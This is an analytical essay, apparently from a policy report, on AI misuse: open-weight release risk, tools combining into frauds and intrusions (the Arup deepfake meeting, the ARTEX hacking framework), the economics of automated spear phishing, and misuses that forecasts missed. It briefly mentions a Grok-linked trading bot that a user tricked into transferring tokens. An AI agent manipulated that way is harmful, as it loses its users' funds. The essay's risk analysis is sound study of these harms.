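Warnings that people would use open models to make sexual pictures of women and children were accurate. The harm began within days of Stable Diffusion's release, and it has had more victims than any other misuse of open models. The claim that fears about open models were overblown is therefore wrong for images.

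Warnings about hacking came too early and blamed open release too much. NTIA pointed out that state-linked groups had used ChatGPT for cyber operations even though open models were available, which suggests that attackers preferred a better model to one they could run privately. But OpenAI and Anthropic can catch only people who use their own services, so we can't tell from the known cases how often attackers use open models.

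On biological weapons the warnings are unresolved, for the same reasons as those about closed models.

### When "low for now" is permanent

Suppose a developer judges a model to be low-risk, with a 10% chance that new tools or new criminal methods will make it cause $100 million of harm a year. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, and the developer takes a month to notice the harm and withdraw it, the expected loss is about $0.8 million (10% of one month's harm). If people have downloaded the model and it stays useful to criminals for five years, the expected loss is $50 million (10% of five years' harm). These figures are invented. The judgment and the evidence for it are the same in both cases, but the expected loss is 60 times as large when the model has been downloaded.

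The benefits of an open model also last for years, so this is not a general argument against release. But a finding that risk is "low for now" is not enough to decide whether to release one. The developer of a closed model can act on that finding and revise it later, while the developer of an open model has to forecast risk for as long as the model will be useful for harm, including whatever people later attach to it or train into it. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

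How long that period lasts varies widely. GPT-2 soon became useless to propagandists because better models replaced it. A hacking model loses some of its value as people repair the flaws it can exploit. An image model stays harmful for longer, because a fake that was good enough to humiliate a classmate in 2022 is still good enough now. A model that could help a novice make a virus might stay dangerous the longest, because laboratory techniques change slowly. Tighter control over the sale of synthetic DNA would reduce that danger.

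The gain from withholding a model also depends on who else is about to release a similar one. If a comparable open model will appear in three months anyway, withholding this one prevents at most three months of added harm. This was roughly the situation with K3.1 Pro. For the same reason, a developer achieves less by withholding a model alone than several developers do by acting together.

NTIA's option to restrict open weights later has the same limit, since it can cover only unreleased models. A developer can keep a similar option by offering a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which became available on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment on July 23, four days before that deadline. With K3.1 Pro the interval was 12 days. OpenAI took nine months to release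 GPT-2, a far weaker model, in stages, and NTIA's report cites an estimate that research on the social effects of each stage takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

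## Capabilities that are harmless alone and harmful together

Developers usually test one model on one task at a time, but criminals use whatever tools they can get. A model that does little damage by itself may supply what their other tools lack. A composition effect is the added risk that appears only when people use two or more capabilities or tools together.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) uses the term "chain of harm" for the events that lead from an AI system's deployment to the damage. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and concluded that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with the model's capability. The database favours incidents that attract the press, so it can't measure that correlation reliably. But a weak correlation would make sense if harm depends on the rest of the chain as well as on the model.

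### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attack has four steps, and all of them must succeed. An attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first two and a 10% chance of completing each of the last two. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole attack is

**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081, or 0.81%**

Two new tools then come out, and each raises one of the weak steps to 90%.

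| Tools available | Chance that the attack succeeds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81% | |
| Only the tool for step three | 7.29% | 6.48 |
| Only the tool for step four | 7.29% | 6.48 |
| Both | 65.61% | 64.80 |

Together, the two tools add 64.80 percentage points to the attack's chance of success, five times the 12.96 points their separate gains add up to. Two teams could each test one tool and correctly report that it leaves the attack with about a 7% chance of success, without knowing that the two tools together would make success likely.

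The order of release also affects how much risk an assessment attributes to each tool. Compared with the world just before each release, the first tool adds 6.5 points and the second adds 58.3, although they contribute equally. The first developer can truthfully say that its product added little risk.

Multiplying the chances like this assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the odds at the next, which is rarely exactly true. The correct figure for each step is the chance of success among attackers who have completed all the earlier ones. Suppose steps three and four need the same skill, so the 10% of attackers who can do one are exactly the 10% who can do the other. The whole attack then succeeds 8.1% of the time, ten times the original answer. A tool for only one of these steps adds nothing, because the people it helps still fail at the other, so testing each tool separately would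 find no added risk. With both tools, the chance rises to 72.9%, provided the same people again succeed at both steps.

Steps can also work against each other. A fast automated break-in may set off alarms that make it harder to steal anything afterwards, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds is then lower than the result of multiplying the separate chances of each step.

### A staged meeting in Hong Kong

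In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction. It seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. According to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator that June, the employee then joined a group video conference that the fraudsters had recorded in advance, using public footage of the officer's face and voice. They gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. The South China Morning Post reported that the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. Arup lost HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

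A police superintendent said the fraudsters had impersonated everyone on the call except the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside.

These fakes could not have answered a question, but they did not need to, because the fraudsters had staged a meeting at which the employee only had to listen. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, later spent about 45 minutes trying to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, and says in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that it wasn't particularly convincing. An assessor who ran the same test might have rated the risk as low, even though the fraud did not depend on live impersonation. Greig called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering", and none of Arup's systems were compromised.

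By the end of May 2024, Hong Kong police had learned of 21 deepfake clips online that impersonated officials or celebrities, but had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result. The clips also used faked faces and voices, but involved no private meeting or follow-up messages. The comparison is rough, because platforms removed the clips and some victims may not have reported their losses. The FBI's figures for 2025 suggest that celebrity fakes can earn fraudsters a lot of money when combined with a fake investment scheme.

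The fraud often fails even with a faked executive and a plausible story. *AI Hacking Incidents*, the public ledger of reported attacks, grades the use of AI in the Arup case as confirmed. It also lists attempts in 2024 to impersonate the chief executives of LastPass, WPP, Ferrari and Wiz. Nobody knows what share of such attempts succeed.

US prosecutors say that one group repeatedly used a similar combination. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes an indictment, announced in November, of three people accused of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million. They allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. According to the allegations, they first sent an employee an email in the chief executive's name, then called using AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes face.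 They then allegedly sent the employee to a lawyer, whom one of the defendants played using a handwritten script. If the allegations are true, the fraud needed a plausible email, a fake lawyer and bank accounts around the world to receive the money, as well as a convincing voice.

### Fake applicants for remote jobs

Someone who wants a remote job under a false identity needs a believable work history, a good interview, a local address for the company laptop and enough skill to keep the job. *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon's tally of such attempts has roughly doubled in a year. CJ Moses, an Amazon security executive, said applicants were using AI to make false work histories harder to spot.

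*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a group that the security firm Nisos infiltrated. The group combined AI-assisted interviews with a laptop farm, where an accomplice keeps employers' computers running so that workers abroad seem to be in the United States. The fraud has since spread from IT to healthcare and sales, according to *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (The Hacker News, 2026).

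Honest applicants also use chatbots to improve their CVs and prepare for interviews, and developers want their models to help with both. Safety testers would have no reason to count either use as dangerous. The fraud also requires a false identity and a laptop farm, so testing every AI model on the market would still miss part of the combination.

The figures don't show how much of the fraud depends on AI. Amazon counted attempts, not hires, and may have become better at spotting them. *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026) reports a figure from a vendor, the start-up Endorsed, and a suspicious pattern does not prove who sent the application. US agencies were also already warning employers about North Korean IT workers in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

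Because every step of the fraud has to succeed, defenders can stop it by blocking any one step. If police shut down a laptop farm, the workers who depend on it lose their apparent location, however well they interviewed. A call to the real chief financial officer, on a number the company already had, would probably have saved Arup $25.6 million.

### ARTEX and other agent frameworks

An agent framework is software that gives a general model tools and a way to divide a long job among several agents. ARTEX, a framework for testing a company's defences by attacking them, contains no AI model, so users connect one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek and describe their goal in ordinary language. ARTEX can't plan an attack without a model, which in turn needs tools to carry one out. Some intrusions with ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours,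 according to an FBI notice summarised in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026).

A developer known as Autumn-27 published the ARTEX framework in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August. The FBI linked it to the theft of personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The FBI said that people with minimal technical expertise could now run complex attacks on several targets at once. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) also warns that such frameworks can chain the steps of an attack and lower the skill an attacker needs.

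Autumn-27 removed the code on October 8. *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026) quotes the developer as saying that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent." An English translation of the code appeared the same day. By late November, the translation had nearly 18,500 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, compared with at most about 2,000 for the original in its first ten weeks.

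The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which people run the program, exposed to the internet between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 90% first appeared after the code was removed. New consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

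The 8,427 consoles did not each belong to a different attacker. Many belonged to researchers and professional testers, and a console was counted twice if it moved to a new internet address. Half were reachable for eight days or less. About 4,200 were online in the final week, which is a better guide to how many were running at once, though it misses any hidden behind a firewall. The removal may not have caused the growth, since security companies and the FBI were publicising ARTEX during those weeks and some people probably installed it out of curiosity. But the figures show that removing the original did not stop the spread.

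Criminals have also used CyberStrikeAI, another framework built for authorised testing. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker spread to three more servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft found the techniques largely familiar, but the attacker changed approach after each failure. Microsoft could not tell how the person and the AI had divided the work.

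Persistence can matter as much as skill. A step that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. A framework that keeps retrying could therefore make an unreliable step fairly reliable, even if the model inside it had not improved. A test that allows one attempt per task would miss this effect.

ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in September and discontinued it in November because of the abuse, but The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies are still available. Meanwhile, the attacker in Microsoft's case had switched to a modified version of ARTEX.

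Restricting each model separately can't fully solve the problem, because research has found that restricted models can do things in combination that none of them does alone.

### Why large gains can change little

The same arithmetic explains false alarms. Suppose a new model raises the chance of success at step three from 10% to 90%, as before, but step four has only a one in 1,000 chance. A test of step three will show a gain of 80 points, while the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.008% to 0.073%. Language models became much better at writing while propagandists still lacked an audience, and better at answering virology questions while the laboratory work remained difficult. The models did improve in both cases, but people who assumed that the chance of a successful attack had risen by as much expected too much harm.

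A ninefold increase in a tiny chance can still matter if the harm is large enough. If a successful attack would cause an epidemic that killed a million people, and someone attempted it once a year, expected deaths would rise from 81 to 729 a year. It would be wrong to forecast that such an attack is now likely, but precautions might still be justified.

The assessors' judgment that the first model is nearly harmless also holds only while step four remains difficult. If another tool later raised that step's success rate to 90%, the attack would succeed 65.6% of the time, even though the first model had not changed.

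### What assessors could have known

Assessors in 2025 could not have tested a model with ARTEX, which didn't exist until July 2026. Assessors also can't try every combination of existing tools, because even twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

But they could often have known what kind of tool was missing. The *RedCode* tests of 2024 and the espionage campaign of 2025 had already shown how much more models could do once people connected them to tools. Anyone who released a strong model in the summer of 2026 should therefore have expected people to put it into something like ARTEX.

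The Arup fraud was also largely foreseeable, although the staged meeting was new. Criminals had long posed as executives by email, and voice cloning had been on sale to the public since January 2023. In August 2023 Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using face-swapping software to apply for loans under stolen identities.

Assessors would make the opposite mistake if they assumed that someone will soon build every missing tool. Translation software, video calls and bank transfers are all used in some frauds, and each would look dangerous if every other step were certain to succeed. Assessors need a specific reason to expect a missing tool, and legitimate demand is a good one. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI were both made for security testing, which companies pay for. Laboratory automation also has legitimate customers, so it is more likely to get around the obstacle in biology than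 a tool that only an attacker would want.

DFRLab's February 2024 review of AI and hacking handled this uncertainty better than most assessments. It named the ability that models still seemed to lack, which was completing several phases of an attack without a person. When agents began to do this in 2025, readers could tell that the review's reassurance no longer held. OpenAI's 2021 conclusion about Codex applied only to the model's capability at the time, and a reader who checked only whether Codex itself had improved could have missed a change in the tools around it.

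## Falling costs: when the same attack becomes worth trying on everyone

An assessor who asked only whether AI lets people do something new could miss a rise in harm, even if they knew every existing tool. The rise in attacks that the British cyber agency reported in autumn 2026 is an example, because AI had made attacks cheaper and faster without giving typical attackers new abilities. An unchanged attack can become worth trying on many more people when it costs less.

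### When an attempt pays

A criminal who wants money will keep attempting an attack only if it pays on average:

**chance of success × gain from a success > cost of an attempt**

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, uses essentially this condition to explain why most internet users aren't regularly harmed even though they ignore most security advice. The cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money. The condition doesn't apply to a state that spies on a rival, or to anyone else who will pay whatever an attack costs.

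Suppose a fraud works on 1% of people and each attempt costs $20, mostly in the fraudster's time. A success takes 100 attempts on average, which costs $2,000, so the fraud is worth trying only on people who would lose more than that. If the cost per attempt falls to $0.10 and the same method still works on 1% of people, a success costs $10 on average, and the fraud is worth trying on anyone who would lose more than $10.

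Now suppose the fraudster works in a city of a million people, where 10,000 residents could each lose $5,000 and the rest could each lose $100.

| Cost per attempt | People worth approaching | Victims | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10,000 | 100 | $500,000 |
| $0.10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $1,490,000 |

The number of victims rises a hundredfold but total losses only triple, because the new victims have less to lose. Someone who tracked only total losses would miss most of the change.

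The $20 row assumes that the fraudster can tell who has $5,000. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who puts work into each victim needs wealth to be both visible and concentrated in a few people. In Herley's example, one person in 100,000 is a viable victim, and the attacker needs one success in ten attempts to make a profit. The attacker then needs an outward sign that is 10,000 times as common among viable victims as among everyone else. If attempts became 200 times cheaper, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and the sign would need to be only 50 times as common. That is still demanding compared with a positive mammogram, which by Herley's figures is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

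Attackers therefore used to choose between sending everyone the same crude message and putting more effort into deceiving a few people. Herley classed spear phishing, which uses facts about a particular person to deceive them, as an attack that doesn't scale. Even crude scams took a lot of work once somebody replied. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that an implausible story helps the scammer because people who would waste the scammer's time don't answer. This screening is less necessary when a chatbot handles the replies.

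Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models let attackers reach many people and tailor the attack to each. They also expect models to make less popular software worth attacking. Criminals have mostly ignored it because a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. In one test, they searched half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, for passwords and other secrets. A language model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, but it cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50. They concluded that some such attacks were still too expensive to use widely but would become less so as models got cheaper.

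### How fast models get cheaper

Models have become cheaper very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year two years later.

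In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that costs fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. This was slower than in an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which found a factor of nine to 900, depending on the task. They attribute their lower figure partly to counting the cost of a whole test instead of the price per token (a fragment of a word), because newer models often write much more before they answer. The median list price also fell, from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026).

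Falling prices help some attackers more than others. Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best models of the day became three to 18 times more expensive each year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. A fraudster who needs a convincing email can get the same ability as last year for a fraction of the price. Someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software wants the best model available, and may pay more for it every year.

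### The phishing experiment

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured both parts of the condition for spear phishing. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who gave their affiliation and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups and recorded who clicked a link.

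Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails written by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. When a person could correct the AI's work, the figure was 56%. The system found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets. Each automated email cost about four cents. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person, or roughly $20 each at the average American wage.

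A click is not a theft. Heiding and colleagues had no good data on how often a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed the median rate from legitimate marketing, 2.35%, and assumed that each victim would lose $136. At American wages, their assumptions give these results for each email:

| | Human experts | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who clicked | 54% | 54% |
| Expected takings | $1.73 | $1.72 |
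| Labour | $17.28 | $0.58 |
| Other costs | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Smallest loss per victim that would cover the costs | About $1,360 | About $50 |

The expert's emails and the automated system's were equally persuasive, but the expert lost more than $15 per email while the system made about $1. Building the system would add an estimated cost of $16,120, which a criminal on Russian wages would recover after about 10,000 emails.

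The calculation counts half an hour of human work for each recipient, but the human experts wrote one email and sent it to everyone in their group of about 25. Split among 25 people, half an hour is 72 seconds each, only slightly more than the minute counted for the automated system. Automation therefore saves a lot of time only when the targets are too varied for one email to suit them all, which is likely in a large campaign. Heiding and colleagues also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and say their profit estimates are probably too high because of this. With such small groups, the true click rates for human and automated emails could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

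Two later studies recorded people's opinions rather than real clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 evaluations of AI-written messages. On a 100-point scale, the most personalised messages scored only 7.6 points higher for convincingness than the least personalised. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared how suspicious people found AI-written and real phishing emails, but did not test the emails on targeted individuals for ethical reasons. The evidence on actual clicks therefore still comes mainly from small studies of older models.

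### What a trial would have to measure

Suppose a person who tailors every email by hand also gets 54% of recipients to click. In an eight-hour day, that person can write to 14 people and get about eight clicks. The automated system takes a minute per email, so in the same day it can write to 480 people and get about 258 clicks. A trial would show no uplift in clicks per email but a 34-fold increase in clicks per working day.

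*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* distinguishes between a higher chance of success ("efficacy uplift"), more attacks ("volume uplift"), and access to larger, better-defended victims ("target uplift"). Falling costs also spread attacks to poorer victims who were not previously worth attacking. The nine security experts who supplied estimates for the study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success. Trials usually measure the chance of success, not the quantities the experts disagreed about most.

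Even a trial that counted output per day couldn't show whether criminals would use the time saved to attack more people. Finding that out takes records from outside the laboratory. Email providers and AI companies could count attempts per account per day. Police could check whether the typical loss per victim is falling while the number of victims rises, as in the invented city. Fluent scams in a language with few speakers, such as Icelandic, would be another sign, because fraudsters previously had to pay someone who could write the language and had few potential victims to recover the money from.

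Each of these counts needs an earlier one for comparison. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) reports a poll in which 98% of Americans suspected that scammers had targeted them, but one poll can't show a rise. Counts can also rise for reasons other than AI. Phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, and ChatGPT came out only near the end of that period.

### Where cost was not the obstacle

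Falling costs matter only if cost was holding attackers back. Propagandists could already make election fakes cheaply without AI, but they lacked an audience. Likewise, being able to clone a voice from a shorter sample made little difference to fraudsters who imitate celebrities, because long recordings of celebrities were already easy to find.

Spam is the longest-running test, because sending another message has cost almost nothing for decades. Yet Herley cites research estimating that all spammers together take in only tens of millions of dollars a year. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. Filters stop much of it. When Heiding and colleagues tried to use real spam as their ordinary scam email, many email programs blocked it, and the researchers had to keep rewriting it until it got through.

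Cashing out can be even harder. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves who steal bank passwords need "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft, and uses this to explain why stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

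Suppose that moving the money in the earlier example costs another $50 per success. Cheap attempts then lower the smallest worthwhile loss from $2,050 to $60, and even free attempts could not lower it below $50. A gang that can move only ten payments a day needs just 1,000 attempts a day at a 1% success rate. More attempts would only let it pick richer victims, so falling costs would not lead it to defraud poorer people.

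Herley's point about mules applies less well to investment and romance scams, in which victims send the money themselves, often as cryptocurrency. Reporters from the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE interviewed 58 victims of online scams, and the only one who recovered any money got it from her bank. If thieves can keep payments this easily, their main constraint is persuading enough people, which language models make cheaper.

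### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use cheap models too. When the cost of an attempt falls from $20 to $0.10, the smallest loss that makes an attack worthwhile falls from $2,000 to $10. Defenders can restore the $2,000 limit by making success 200 times rarer, which would require a filter that stops 99.5% of the messages that used to get through. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. A filter that good would raise the limit from $10 to about $364, undoing much of the attackers' gain but not all of it. The model also flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable.

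Further price cuts may help email defenders more than attackers. The model accounts for only four of the 63 cents that an automated phishing email costs at American wages, so even a free model would save the attacker only about 6%. An email provider that uses a model to check messages pays mostly for the model, so a lower price could let it check messages it now delivers unchecked.

Companies can also add layers of defence. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how well these hold up against many different attempts:

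**chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ**

If each of ten defences fails 43% of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 0.1% chance of getting through all of them. If attempts become 200 times cheaper and the attacker makes 1,000, the chance rises to 19%. Adding seven more defences of the same kind brings it back below 0.1%. Each added defence cuts an attempt's chance of success by more than half, so a modest number of them can offset a large increase in attempts.

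This works only if the defences fail independently. If one stolen administrator's password opens all 17, they amount to a single defence. The attacker must also have to start over each time. An attacker who learns how to beat each layer and can return to it will eventually get through them all unless somebody notices. In Lohn's example of this kind of attack, a target has 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and it detects 5% of attempts. The chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers succeeds is just under 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

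Large companies can build such defences, but a pensioner or a small shop may have only a spam filter, a bank and their own suspicion. Small targets like these also become worth attacking when costs fall. Much of their protection therefore has to come from email providers and banks, which can improve a filter or delay suspicious transfers for millions of customers.

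## Uses that nobody listed

An assessor can estimate an attack's cost or chance of success only after somebody has thought of it. Since 2018 researchers have published several lists of ways people might misuse AI. Many of the listed misuses have since happened, but the lists left out some that are now familiar, especially those committed by people who know their victims.

### The scenarios of 2018

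*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and colleagues, 2018), written after a workshop of technical and policy experts, has the longest of these lists. Its 19 scenarios are eight attacks on computer systems, five physical attacks and six political ones. Brundage and colleagues did not present them as firm forecasts and wrote that some might not be technically possible within five years, so five years is a reasonable dividing line between early and late.

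| Outcome by December 2026 | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Came about by early 2023 (3) | State surveillance of dissent; fabricated video and audio of politicians; manipulation of what platforms show their users |
| Came about later (6) | Automated deception of chosen victims; automated discovery of software flaws; more capable automated hacking; automation of criminals' routine tasks; attacks on AI inside other products; copying a closed model by questioning it |
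| Not seen outside war (5) | Terrorist use of commercial AI systems; self-aiming weapons for unskilled attackers; one person attacking with many drones; drone swarms; autonomous attacks launched from far away |
| Hard to tell (5) | Bots that imitate human visitors to overwhelm a website; choosing victims by estimated wealth; disinformation tailored to individual swing voters; identifying influential people to deceive or recruit; flooding information channels with noise |

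The late scenarios came about roughly as described. Brundage and colleagues thought a chatbot might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of August 2026 lists a 2025 fraud attempt in which scammers reportedly used live fake video to impersonate the chief executive of Veriff, an identity-verification company. It also lists a ransomware operation reportedly run by a language model, and a trading bot linked to Grok that a user reportedly tricked into transferring $200,000 in digital tokens. As recently as October 2025, Hoffmann found that most recorded attacks on AI systems were still researchers' experiments.

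The physical scenarios were the least accurate. In one from the 2018 report, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb kills a German finance minister. Hoffmann cites reports of AI-enabled weapons and targeting in the wars involving Ukraine and Israel, but the 2018 report's main concern was terrorists and other small groups. The robots and vehicles in Atherton's 2026 roundups are mainly robotaxis and delivery robots that malfunctioned or had accidents.

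The last five scenarios are hard to score because they leave little public trace. For example, fraud victims seldom learn whether software picked them out because they were wealthy.

Nine of the 19 scenarios had therefore clearly come about outside war, a respectable result for a list that wasn't presented as a forecast. But the list didn't indicate which misuses would be common, so a reader couldn't have known to worry more about fraud than about drone swarms.

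### Two shorter lists

In 2019, OpenAI named four possible misuses of models like GPT-2, from misleading news to phishing, and added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate. The warnings about the four named misuses were false alarms for GPT-2 itself, but all four misuses came about with later models. In 2024, for example, spammers reportedly used OpenAI's service to write messages for website chats and contact forms.

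The best clue to the misuses OpenAI missed was its own list of GPT-2's benefits. Solaiman and colleagues included code completion and chatbots among the good uses, but neither appeared among the four misuses. Criminals later used models that could write code to help make malware, and fraudsters used conversational models to keep many victims talking at once. GPT-2 was too weak for either, so leaving them out did no harm in 2019, but anyone who reused the list for a stronger model would have missed both.

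Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven misuses in February 2024: biological weapons, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams, targeted phishing, disinformation, sexual images made without consent, and child abuse imagery. People were already using AI for voice-cloning scams and both kinds of sexual imagery, so including those took little foresight. Serious automated hacking came later, and disinformation appeared without the effect on elections that many had predicted. No publicly known biological attack has been linked to the use of an AI model. Kapoor and colleagues were collecting concerns others had raised about open models rather than predicting every misuse, so their omissions reflect what the field was discussing at the time.

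### What incident databases record

Incident databases are the obvious place to look for misuses that the lists omitted. The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit has run since November 2020, had more than 1,600 entries by the end of July 2026. The OECD's monitor has about 19,300, roughly twelve times as many, but it uses software to process news reports and also counts hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. One entry in either database can cover several events.

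Whether AI incidents are rising or falling depends on the measure. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, while the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Editors' choices also affect what these databases contain. Atherton's August roundup covers 148 new entries, 25 of them about political influence. Fourteen of those 25 are about Kosovo, because Atherton saw reports of faked election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton acknowledges that the high number reflects this search more than the situation in Kosovo. The databases can therefore show that a misuse exists, and repeated cases suggest that it isn't a one-off, but the databases can't show how common it is.

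In MIT's incident tracker, malicious actors account for more reported incidents than any other category of risk, and the vast majority of those incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

### What the lists left out

The cases below come from the OECD's monitor and Atherton's roundups of August, May (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026) and February (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). Several are allegations that no court has tested.

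| Misuse | Reported case | Was it on the lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged evidence | A Florida woman went to jail after an ex-boyfriend allegedly submitted a faked screenshot of text messages (November 2024) | Partly: the 2018 report discussed forged video evidence, mainly as a political danger |
| Forged proof of payment | Someone used an AI-made bank transfer in an attempted fraud against the city of Naples (November 2026) | No |
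| Defeating identity checks | Fraudsters in Ahmedabad used deepfakes to change the phone number linked to a businessman's national identity record (April 2026) | Only as impersonation in general |
| False emergencies | Someone used a picture of a nonexistent man in false burglary and sexual battery reports in Florida (October 2025) | No |
| Fake medical endorsements | A London hospital trust warned of videos in which its clinicians seemed to recommend weight-loss patches (January 2026) | No |
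| Sexual images of classmates | Students in Tasmania made pornographic images of female classmates (April 2026) | Partly: Kapoor and colleagues included images of people the offender knows |
| Planning an ordinary assault | An attacker used ChatGPT in planning a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland (May 2025) | No |

The school cases were not isolated. Atherton's February roundup identifies seven involving minors among the 108 entries added in three months. In one, somebody made and sold sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico. In another, Malaysian police arrested a teenager accused of selling images of schoolmates and former pupils. These two cases suggest that some people also do it for money, although most discussion of these images assumes that the motive is cruelty or showing off.

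The Finnish case is harder to interpret because people planned stabbings long before chatbots existed. The attacker's use of one doesn't show that it made the attack more likely or more harmful. The case belongs in the table because the lists omitted this use, but its added risk is unknown.

The 2018 report partly anticipated the abuse of access to AI services. It foresaw people copying closed models, but did not mention fraudulent accounts. Atherton's May roundup reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using such accounts to copy Claude's abilities on a large scale. The roundup also lists malicious add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw that stole users' login details in February 2026. Neither case is exactly the theft of a paid AI account, although thieves could use stolen login details to take one over.

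### Offenders who know their victims

Some of these harms were visible before the lists appeared. In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues gave only one paragraph to the face-swapped pornographic videos that had spread on Reddit in late 2017. They treated the videos as an early sign that people would stop trusting what they see, and did not discuss there how the videos affected the people shown. Deeptrace's 2019 count of pornographic deepfakes was a clearer warning because it recorded what people were already doing, while the 2018 report mostly described what they might do.

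Solaiman and colleagues also came close. They expected easy-to-use text-generation tools and compared them with the DeepFakes app, which had shown that a simple interface could let unskilled people do harm. But they were writing about a text model and applied the lesson only to text.

Assessors paid some attention to ordinary criminals as well as hostile states. Most of the eight computer scenarios in the 2018 report would suit ordinary criminals, and one of its stories is about a gang that extorts €300 each from tens of millions of people. The report overlooked classmates, former partners and others with a personal reason to hurt somebody.

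Solaiman and colleagues' account of motives has the same gap. They expected misuse by people who wanted to make money, advance a political agenda or cause chaos and confusion. None of these motives quite fits a jealous ex-boyfriend or a boy trying to impress his friends. Such people had little reason to discuss their plans on the forums that OpenAI monitored, and most would not have thought of themselves as attackers.

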